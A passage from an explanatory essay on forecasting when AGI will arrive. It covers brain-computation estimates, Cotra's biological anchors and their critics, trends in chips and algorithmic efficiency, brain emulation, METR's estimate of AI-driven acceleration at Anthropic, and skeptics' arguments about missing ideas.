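Hanson's calculation also assumes that each subfield has to reach human level through its own progress alone. In 2012, translation, summarisation, question answering and program writing were largely separate subjects with their own methods. One language model can now do all four, and most of that progress came from a method that specialists in any one of them could easily have left out of their estimates. Slow past progress may still be a useful guide for a subject such as robotic manipulation, where methods from elsewhere have helped less so far. Anyone repeating Hanson's survey could ask researchers how much of their subfield's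 recent progress came from methods developed for something else.

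## Do faster hardware and neuroscience count as progress?

Researchers in every subfield of AI have gained from faster computers, which most of them had no part in building, and some of their methods began as ideas about the brain. But neither a faster chip nor a map of a fly's brain can do anything intelligent by itself. Anyone who cites either as a sign that AGI is near needs an argument that connects it to what machines can do. The oldest such argument compares the speed of computers with the speed of the brain.

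### From the brain's speed to a date

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computation it would take to do the job of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and scaled this up to about 10^13 (ten trillion) operations per second for the whole brain. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive at around the same time. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but human-level AI had not arrived by 2010.

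The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument but allowed time to develop the software. According to Dettmers (2015), Kurzweil expected computers to match the brain's computing power by 2020 and AI to match human intelligence by 2030, because programmers can develop such software only once they have fast enough machines. Deep learning fits this pattern. Dettmers notes that researchers had good ideas in the 1990s but couldn't make much use of them until they had graphics chips.

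Estimates of the brain's speed have become more careful since Moravec's, though not much more certain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The most influential method counts synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 of them. If each passes a signal about once a second, and reproducing the signal's effect takes 1 to 10 operations, the total is between 10^14 and 10^16 operations per second, with 10^15 in the middle.

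A second method scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did. A third uses physics to set an upper limit, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain runs on only about 20 watts. Carlsmith considers 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gives a chance of under 10% that a machine would need more than 10^21. Carlsmith's training is in philosophy, and he warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus and that the experts he consulted may have leaned toward low figures.

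A computer can also be well ahead of the brain in arithmetic but well behind it in moving information around. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* compared how fast brains and computers do the latter. By that measure, the brain was between one and about thirty times as powerful as the supercomputer Sequoia, the record holder at the time. But Sequoia could do about 16 times as much arithmetic as Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

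If 10^15 operations per second is about right, computers fast enough to run a human-level AI have existed for years. In 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could do 10^14 operations per second, and the largest supercomputer could do 4×10^17. Moravec's argument mainly left out the computation needed to find the right program. In machine learning, this is largely the computation used in training. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19, a billion times as many, to train.

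### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the cost of training in a 2020 report on "biological anchors". The report asked how many operations it would take to train a transformative model, one that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast if people ran many copies of it. Cotra considered six possible answers, each based on something in biology, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI, in a guide to the report, lists these figures:

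| Anchor | What it assumes training requires | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does while growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
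| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after weeks or years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are much too low.

The three "horizon" anchors differ in how long a model has to act before it gets feedback during training. A language model predicting the next word gets feedback immediately, while a model playing StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game first. If each round of feedback takes a thousand times as long, training takes roughly a thousand times as much computation. These horizons are different from METR's time horizons.

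Cotra then estimated when a company could afford each amount, assuming that chips would get cheaper, companies would spend more, and better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra described the individual estimates as "very much in flux".

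### Testing the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check, because companies have already done that much computation. Cotra explained the arithmetic in an interview with Filan (2021). A person takes about 30 years, or roughly 10^9 seconds, to become an adult. At 10^15 operations per second, the brain does about 10^24 operations in that time. If developers had a learning algorithm as good as a baby's, that should be enough to train a machine to an adult level.

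GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. Google's PaLM passed the anchor in 2022 with about 2.5×10^24. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26, or 500 times the anchor. These models store far more facts than any adult knows, but none meets the stricter definitions of AGI.

The raw anchor therefore failed, though this doesn't show which of its assumptions was wrong. Developers' learning algorithms may be much less efficient than a child's, or the brain may do more than 10^15 operations per second. At 10^17 operations per second, the upper end of Carlsmith's plausible range, the same calculation gives a total of 10^26 operations, and Grok 4 used only five times that.

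Cotra doubted the raw figure. In the interview with Filan, Cotra said that models had always taken longer than people to learn a task. Cotra also reasoned that if training a transformative model cost only a million dollars, somebody would very likely have done it already. Because of these doubts, the anchor's median in the table is 10^28, ten thousand times the raw figure, and its weight is only 5%.

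No publicly known training run has reached 10^28 operations. However, Cotra's figures assume the algorithms of 2020, and newer algorithms need fewer operations to get the same result. If efficiency tripled every year, five years of progress would make each operation as effective as 243 operations in 2020, so Grok 4's training would be equivalent to about 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms. By this rough calculation, developers have passed even the adjusted lifetime anchor without reaching AGI. The next anchor, the short horizon, is still about a thousand times higher.

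### Why the 2052 date may be too late

In February 2026, Scott Alexander identified a large error in the report's assumptions in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He also wrote that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". That goes too far as a description of expert opinion, since a few months later the median expert in LEAP gave 2050.

The error is in effective compute, the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6 times a year. A 2025 review by John Crox, which Alexander cites, put the real figure at about 10.7. Getting from GPT-3's 10^23 operations to the medium-horizon anchor of 3×10^34 takes about 21 years at the first rate and 11 at the second, which gives a date of 2041 or 2031. Cotra's own median was later, partly because she expected growth to slow. Crox put the newer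 growth rates into an updated version of the model and got 2030.

Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to grow by about 30% a year but which tripled each year. Cotra had said this part of the model got the least attention. The main evidence for the estimate was a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 researchers could match its performance with 44 times less computation, so the computation needed had fallen by a factor of about 1.7 each year. Cotra assumed even slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly practice on a task that no model can do yet. Astral Codex Ten reports that later research found efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, because researchers haven't yet used up the easy improvements.

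### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Yudkowsky objected to the method itself, arguing that the amount of computation a brain uses is a poor guide to how much a machine built on different principles would need. Moravec could extend a graph of computer speeds, but he didn't know how quickly people would learn to build AI or how much computation they would need at each stage of that learning. Yudkowsky thought Cotra lacked the same knowledge, and he expected new methods to make the calculations irrelevant. He also noted that Cotra's median forecast, about 30 years away, fit Platt's Law.

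One reply is that new methods would only make AGI come sooner. Epoch AI points out that training a single enormous model is an unusually brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit on when AGI will arrive, since someone may find a cheaper way first. This reply holds only if brute force would eventually succeed, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that models built exactly like GPT-3 would stop improving not far above its level. Today's models are much better than GPT-3, but developers have also changed how they train and run them, so his suspicion about that design remains largely untested.

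Alexander thinks Cotra was right that progress would be smooth and measurable, because no new approach had replaced deep learning by early 2026. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees and treats test-time compute, which lets a model reason for longer, as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier generation of GPT took about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much as GPT-4, because some of the improvement came from longer reasoning. A commenter replied that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace training for most purposes.

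More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, worms whose nervous systems have little to do with how humans became intelligent. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* considers this a sign that the method no longer reflected reality. Astral Codex Ten answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so using only the most plausible one, a human-sized brain with feedback after hours or days, barely changes the forecast. That is a good defense of the final date, but it also means the less plausible anchors added little to it.

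David Schneider-Joseph raised what may be the most serious problem, in a comment that Alexander later highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra assumed that AI models were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, despite enormous improvements in machine learning between those years, so an estimate based on them can't show how far AI has to go.

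The brain is therefore a poor basis for dating AGI. It shows that general intelligence is possible on about 20 watts, but estimates of what a machine would need range from 10^24 to 10^41 operations. Cotra's method of adding up the growth in spending, chips and efficiency is more useful, because forecasters can apply it to any target. According to *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, Daniel Kokotajlo kept this framework and replaced the biological figures with other estimates.

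### Chips, spending and efficiency

A company can increase its training compute by spending more money, by getting more computation for each dollar or by running its chips for longer on one model. It can also improve its algorithms and get a better model from the same computation. These have grown at different rates:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | Epoch AI |
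| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | About 5 times | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 times | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 times | Epoch AI |

The first figure, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, means that the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. It had grown about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Spending is also now so large that it will be hard to keep multiplying. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

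Chip sales are a poor guide to how capable the best models are. Companies use chips to run experiments and answer users' requests as well as to train models, and firms that don't build leading models own much of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's total stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. All of that growth could have gone into serving more customers without making any model more capable.

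Anthropic's recent models show that capability can grow without a matching growth in training compute. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. That is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, an older model, yet some of them were the most capable in the world when they came out. Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan also says that public estimates of the models' training compute have usually been too high, so outsiders have probably attributed to chips some of the gains that came from better methods.

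Outside estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published by Ho and colleagues in December 2025, puts the improvement at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives a lower figure, with models becoming three times cheaper to develop each year. If a company trained a model with the same amount of computation every year, sixfold gains would make its model after two years as good as one trained with 36 times the computation and the original methods. With threefold gains, the multiple would be nine. After five years the multiples would be 7,776 and 243, so anyone who forecasts AGI from effective compute needs to choose between the estimates very carefully.

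Kaplan also published a graph of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar graph a month earlier, and both show the loss falling. This is direct evidence that the models are improving at prediction, but it can't show how much of the improvement comes from computation and how much from better methods. It also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning.

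Even if better algorithms now matter most, researchers need chips to find them, because they have to test each idea by training models. A shortage of chips would therefore slow algorithmic progress too. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. AI now does some of this research, and METR thinks that is probably the main reason Anthropic has sped up.

### What researchers said about the causes

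In 2023, ESPAI's respondents gave a different answer from Kaplan's. The survey asked them how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade if only half as much of one input had been available. The five inputs were researchers' effort, cheaper computation, work on training data, funding and better algorithms. Grace and colleagues found that respondents thought cheaper computation mattered most, and researchers' effort and better algorithms least. The differences were small, and respondents thought all five had contributed substantially.

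The wording may have favored computation. For funding, "half" meant half the money, but for the cost of computing, it meant that the cost had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the cost had fallen to a hundredth of its original level, respondents had to imagine that it had fallen only to a tenth, so a budget would have bought a tenth as much computation as it actually did. Many people also answered 0% or 100%, so Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question.

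The survey and Kaplan also cover different periods. In the decade before 2023, researchers went from training on a few graphics chips to training on many thousands, so computation could easily have mattered more than it has since. It is also hard to imagine removing one input without affecting the others, because researchers with half the chips would have found fewer good algorithms, and companies would have had less reason to buy chips if the algorithms were worse.

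Faster hardware was a precondition for modern AI, because deep learning barely worked without it. It still contributes to progress, but now largely through the experiments it makes possible. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing one of the few inputs to AGI forecasts with real predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware. They also want independent researchers to test forecasting models based on those trends as rigorously as climate models are tested. Chip sales can show how much computation companies will have in 2028, but forecasters still have to estimate how much AGI requires.

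### Copying a brain

Neuroscience might lead to AGI without anyone understanding how intelligence works. If researchers could map a human brain in enough detail and simulate it on a computer, the simulation should think as the person did. The first step is a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections. Researchers make one by cutting the tissue into very thin slices and photographing each with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

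| Map | Year | Cells | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons | About 7,000 |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | About 139,000 neurons | About 50 million |
| Mouse, one cubic millimeter of visual cortex | 2025 | More than 200,000, including cells other than neurons | About 523 million |
| Human, whole brain | Not yet mapped | About 86 billion neurons | 10^14 to 10^15 |

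The fly map has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm map, but a human brain has about 600,000 times as many as the fly's. Storage alone would be a serious problem, because the images of the mouse tissue take up about 1.6 petabytes (1.6 million gigabytes) and a human brain is more than a million times larger than that tissue.

A connectome, mapped from a dead brain, also leaves out much of what a simulation needs. It shows which neurons connect but not exactly how strongly each one affects the next, or how those effects change as the animal learns. It also mostly misses chemical signals that spread through the tissue without synapses. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in living roundworms one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of these chemical signals.

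The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and colleagues, updates a 2008 roadmap for simulating whole brains. It divides the work into recording neurons' activity, mapping their connections and building working models. A map of the connections isn't enough on its own. Scientists had the roundworm's wiring diagram for nearly four decades before the report came out, and they still had no simulation that reproduced everything the worm does.

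Simulations of the fly brain have been more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in the map the same simple rule, which was to add up incoming signals and fire when they pass a threshold. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons help the fly start to feed. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues started with the wiring of the fly's visual system and used deep learning to fill in the missing values by training the network to detect motion. Its simulated neurons then behaved much like the real ones in 26 earlier studies. So wiring reveals a good deal about what a circuit does, at least for fairly simple behavior. But neither model learns from experience, which is the ability a copy of a human brain would need most.

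IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, launched the mouse project in 2016 to improve machine learning by working out the brain's algorithms. By the time the map came out in 2025, language models, which used nothing from it, had passed most of the milestones people had set for AI. So far, AI has helped brain mapping more than brain mapping has helped AI. Tracing the fly's neurons would have been hopeless without AI, and even with it, people spent about 33 person-years on corrections.

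Brain emulation is therefore a separate route to AGI. A faithful copy of a skilled adult's brain would meet most definitions of AGI if it ran cheaply enough, even if people understood little about how it worked. But progress on fly brains provides almost no evidence about whether systems like Claude or GPT will reach AGI by 2030, and the failure to simulate a worm is no reason to think they won't.

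### Borrowing from the brain

AI researchers have also taken individual ideas from the brain, starting with the artificial neuron. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. Today's language models still consist largely of units that add up weighted inputs, though these units only loosely resemble real neurons.

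Convolutional networks have the clearest line of descent from neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in a cat's visual cortex that responded to edges at a particular angle and place, and others that responded to the same edge even if it moved slightly. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers modeled on these two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun and colleagues later trained similar networks to read handwritten digits. AlexNet, the image-recognition network in Cotra's efficiency estimate, is a larger version that ran on graphics chips.

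The useful idea is to look for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. If every pixel in a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel picture had its own connection to every unit in an equally large next layer, the layer would need 10^12 adjustable numbers. A filter that covers a 3-by-3 patch needs only nine, because the network uses the same filter at every position. Engineers took the principle from the brain but improved on it in a way that suits computers, since the brain can't reuse one filter across the image when each part of the visual cortex has its own synapses.

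The second well-known example, reward prediction, has a more complicated history. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, drawing on psychologists' theories of how animals learn, developed a method in which a program learns from the difference between what it expected and what happened:

error = reward + γ × (value of the new situation) − (value of the old situation)

The value of a situation is the total reward the program expects from then on, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If things turn out better than expected, the error is positive and the program raises its estimate for the previous situation. This is how it learns to recognise a good move long before the game is won.

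In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys seem to signal the same error. When a monkey receives juice unexpectedly, these neurons fire rapidly. Once the monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, they fire at the light and no longer react to the juice. If the juice does not come, their firing drops when it was due. Neuroscientists got this theory from AI researchers, who had taken the underlying idea from psychology.

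The recent breakthroughs owe much less to research on the brain. Of Todd's four drivers of progress, only reinforcement learning has clear roots in the study of animals. When DeepSeek trained its R1 model, it compared the reward for each answer with the average for several answers to the same problem. The model still learns from results that are better or worse than expected, but the method doesn't need the detailed predictions that seem to match dopamine. Pretraining on huge amounts of text came from work on language and computing, as did attention, despite its psychological name. Backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each number in a network, came from mathematics, and nobody has shown that the brain does anything equivalent.

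Ideas from the brain therefore contributed more to AI's progress in its early decades than they have recently. They could become more important again if developers run into problems that brains have solved. Long-term memory is a good candidate, because models still learn almost nothing lasting from use. According to a well-known theory, a brain structure called the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them so that the cortex can absorb them gradually without losing older knowledge. DeepMind's Atari-playing system of 2015 used a simple form of replay, storing past moves and training on them again. If a similar method let a language model learn a job over months, neuroscience would have helped close one of the clearest gaps between current systems and AGI.

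## Why do experts who see the same systems disagree?

In August 2026 three forecasters at the AI Futures Project published separate forecasts for the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They had built one model together and used the same data, but Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

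All three had seen the same evidence, so they must differ about what it implies for systems that don't exist yet. People who expect AGI soon usually point to the steady rise in measured abilities, or to AI's growing role in its own development. People who expect it later usually think that current systems lack an ability nobody knows how to build, or that scarce chips and slow experiments will hold research back.

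### Extending the trend

If AI abilities have risen steadily through several changes of method, forecasters can extrapolate the trend without knowing which method will come next or assuming a particular breakthrough. The usual example is METR's time horizons, which Kinniment and colleagues found doubling about every 3.6 months.

To get a date from the trend line, a forecaster has to choose the task length at which it ends. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, done with 80% success. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that the change came after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. A working year is about 2,000 hours. METR's May figure for the Mythos model, at the same success rate, was 3.1 hours, so reaching one year takes a little over nine doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that means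 early 2029. Requiring three years instead would add less than six months.

The date therefore depends little on the exact endpoint, if there is one. Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They also note that people strongly disagree about how much the doublings will speed up. Anyone who uses this trend to predict an Automated Coder well before 2029 has to assume some speedup.

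Because of these weaknesses, the team added two other methods in August, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But revenue can be misleading. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises, even if neither company's growth speeds up.

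Sarma and colleagues separate two questions that people often treat as one: whether larger models and more computation will keep producing gains, and whether those gains will add up to general intelligence. The trend on software tasks is good evidence on the first question but much weaker evidence on the second, because models can keep improving at those tasks without ever gaining the abilities that the tasks leave out.

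### METR's estimate for Anthropic

If AI speeds up AI research, better models arrive sooner and speed up the research further. The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in the 1960s and called its extreme form an "intelligence explosion".

METR looked for signs of it at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

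The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

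Different choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Access to unreleased models also contributes to the disagreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the old rate of progress, but that the speed-up is clear when Anthropic's internal models are included. To some extent, then, experts inside and outside the companies have been looking at different systems.

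METR guesses that AI itself causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because of Anthropic's redactions. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine them.

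### How much faster researchers would have to work

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic study and did not see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (½ + ½ × 3 = 2). If methods normally contribute two thirds, they have to arrive 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

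Finding better methods takes labor and experiments, and experiments need chips. Cotra assumes that labor and chips matter equally, so with a fixed number of chips, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor. Making discoveries two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labor. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner when progress is faster. Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much labor.

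Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is surprisingly close. But staff may overestimate how much their tools help, and other figures from this year are much lower. In February METR found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, although METR thought this estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April an internal Anthropic survey found an average reported speed-up of four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that staff were getting as much done as they would if they did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

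Kwa (2026), also of METR, started instead from the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. That assumption may be too generous, since Chen and Stratton found that firms using coding agents wrote 30% more code without finishing significantly more software. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with this conclusion.

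Anthropic may also have given its researchers more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tripling progress takes 7.4 times the labor with no extra compute, but only 4.2 times if the company also doubles its research compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong reason to buy more chips for them, and that accounting for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because the chips used to test ideas are separate from those used to train the final model.

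A defender of METR's figure could reply that the chips were worth buying only because AI had made the researchers faster. Even if AI therefore deserves the credit, a forecast still depends on how long Anthropic can keep adding chips at that rate.

### The AI Futures Project's update of 10 November

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up caused by AI alone at 1.7, which matches 2^0.8 (about 1.74). The exponent of 0.8 attributes 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale and leaves a factor of 1.15 for everything else (1.74 × 1.15 = 2). Attributing 80% of the increase from 1 to 2 to AI would instead give 1.8. The difference between these methods is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's range of 1.3 to 3, which becomes 1.2 to 2.4 with the same exponent.

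The team had not expected anything like this. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. His assumptions about coding implied a much smaller speed-up. In August he thought that AI made coding twice as fast and that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, which would make coding about 2.5 times as fast by November. On Cotra's reasoning, a 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress takes at least four times as much research labor of every kind, and coding is usually the part that AI speeds up most.

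So either AI was already helping much more than the team believed, or the model underestimated how much that help does for progress. The team looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. It then estimated again, in several ways, when a company would have a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
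| Extend Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the old model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of these methods depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the self-reports may be too optimistic and that their quickly written update may contain mistakes, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Several of the methods also leave out any further acceleration, which would make their dates too late.

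The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from a small minority of simulations in a model whose predictions had just been badly wrong, and those simulations tend to assume that AI is already very good at research. When the team also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates moved later.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. When growth is self-reinforcing, a small error in estimating the rate of acceleration can make the forecast date much too early or much too late.

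### How well AI chooses experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests a skill the feedback argument depends on. It gives models eight open-ended problems like those in leading AI research. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent, so being better at programming gives a model no advantage. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

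The score measures how much experimental compute a model saves relative to an expert, so a model that reaches the expert's result with half the compute scores 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the model with the best human attempt on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the human cost per run. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead over the experts is fairly secure, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

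Since December 2025 this score has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But if the models are ranked by the quality of their final results, the pace hasn't changed, and the doubling time is 14.6 months. The two trends can differ because most projects improve quickly at first and then level off. A model that ends only slightly ahead of an expert may therefore have passed the expert's final result before using half of its computation. TasteVal is strong evidence that AI can reduce the computation that experiments need, and weaker evidence that it can reach results people can't.

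The problems were also fixed in advance. Nobody asked the models which problems were worth solving.

### Missing ideas

Many researchers doubt that scaling up current AI approaches will lead to AGI. In a survey for the *Future of AI Research* report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents called this outcome "unlikely" or "very unlikely" (van der Weij). A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the report, and 475 other researchers answered the survey (AIhub, 2025). Two thirds of the respondents worked at universities and 19% at companies, and 53% were in North America (The Decoder).

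The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when scaling mostly meant training larger language models on more text. OpenAI had previewed its reasoning model o1 only in September 2024. Respondents who had larger pretrained models in mind may well have been right, because much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Others may have counted those methods as current approaches too, in which case they were making a bolder claim that is still unresolved.

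On either reading, the answer doesn't imply a date. Suppose two researchers agree that AGI needs two new ideas. The first expects the field to find such an idea every two years, and the second every 15. They would give AAAI the same answer, but the first would expect AGI in about four years and the second in about 30. The 76% would count against near dates only if new ideas were also slow to arrive, though it is often quoted as evidence against them.

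Skeptics most often say that the missing ideas concern continual learning, data efficiency and planning.

Continual learning means getting better at a job by doing it. A company could keep training a model after its release, but a neural network that trains only on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The company would also have to keep a separately trained version for each customer and stop these versions from learning mistakes or private information. Optimists think that written notes and very long inputs can replace this further training.

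Language models learn from data far less efficiently than people do. A child hears roughly 100 million words by about age 12. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 model on some 15 trillion word fragments, more than 100,000 times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because children also learn by seeing and touching, are born with brains shaped by evolution, and come to know far less about tax law or chemistry than a language model does. Still, inefficient learning is a serious handicap wherever examples are scarce. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that the supply of suitable training data may not keep up with larger models. It also raises the possibility that models trained on human concepts become unable to form new ones. The mathematical results of 2026 make this less likely, but they don't rule it out, because OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture with known tools.

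Planning was once the skeptics' strongest example. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues had language models plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Some models did fairly well until the researchers replaced the ordinary words with meaningless ones, which left the logic of the puzzles unchanged. No standard language model solved even 5% of the reworded puzzles. The preview of o1, which was trained in a new way, solved about half of them and nearly all of the originals, sharply narrowing a gap that had looked fundamental.

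The skeptics were right that bigger models alone were not fixing the problem, but a fix did come soon, as the optimists had predicted. This history is weak evidence about continual learning, where a model's own software can't simply check the answer.

### Bottlenecks

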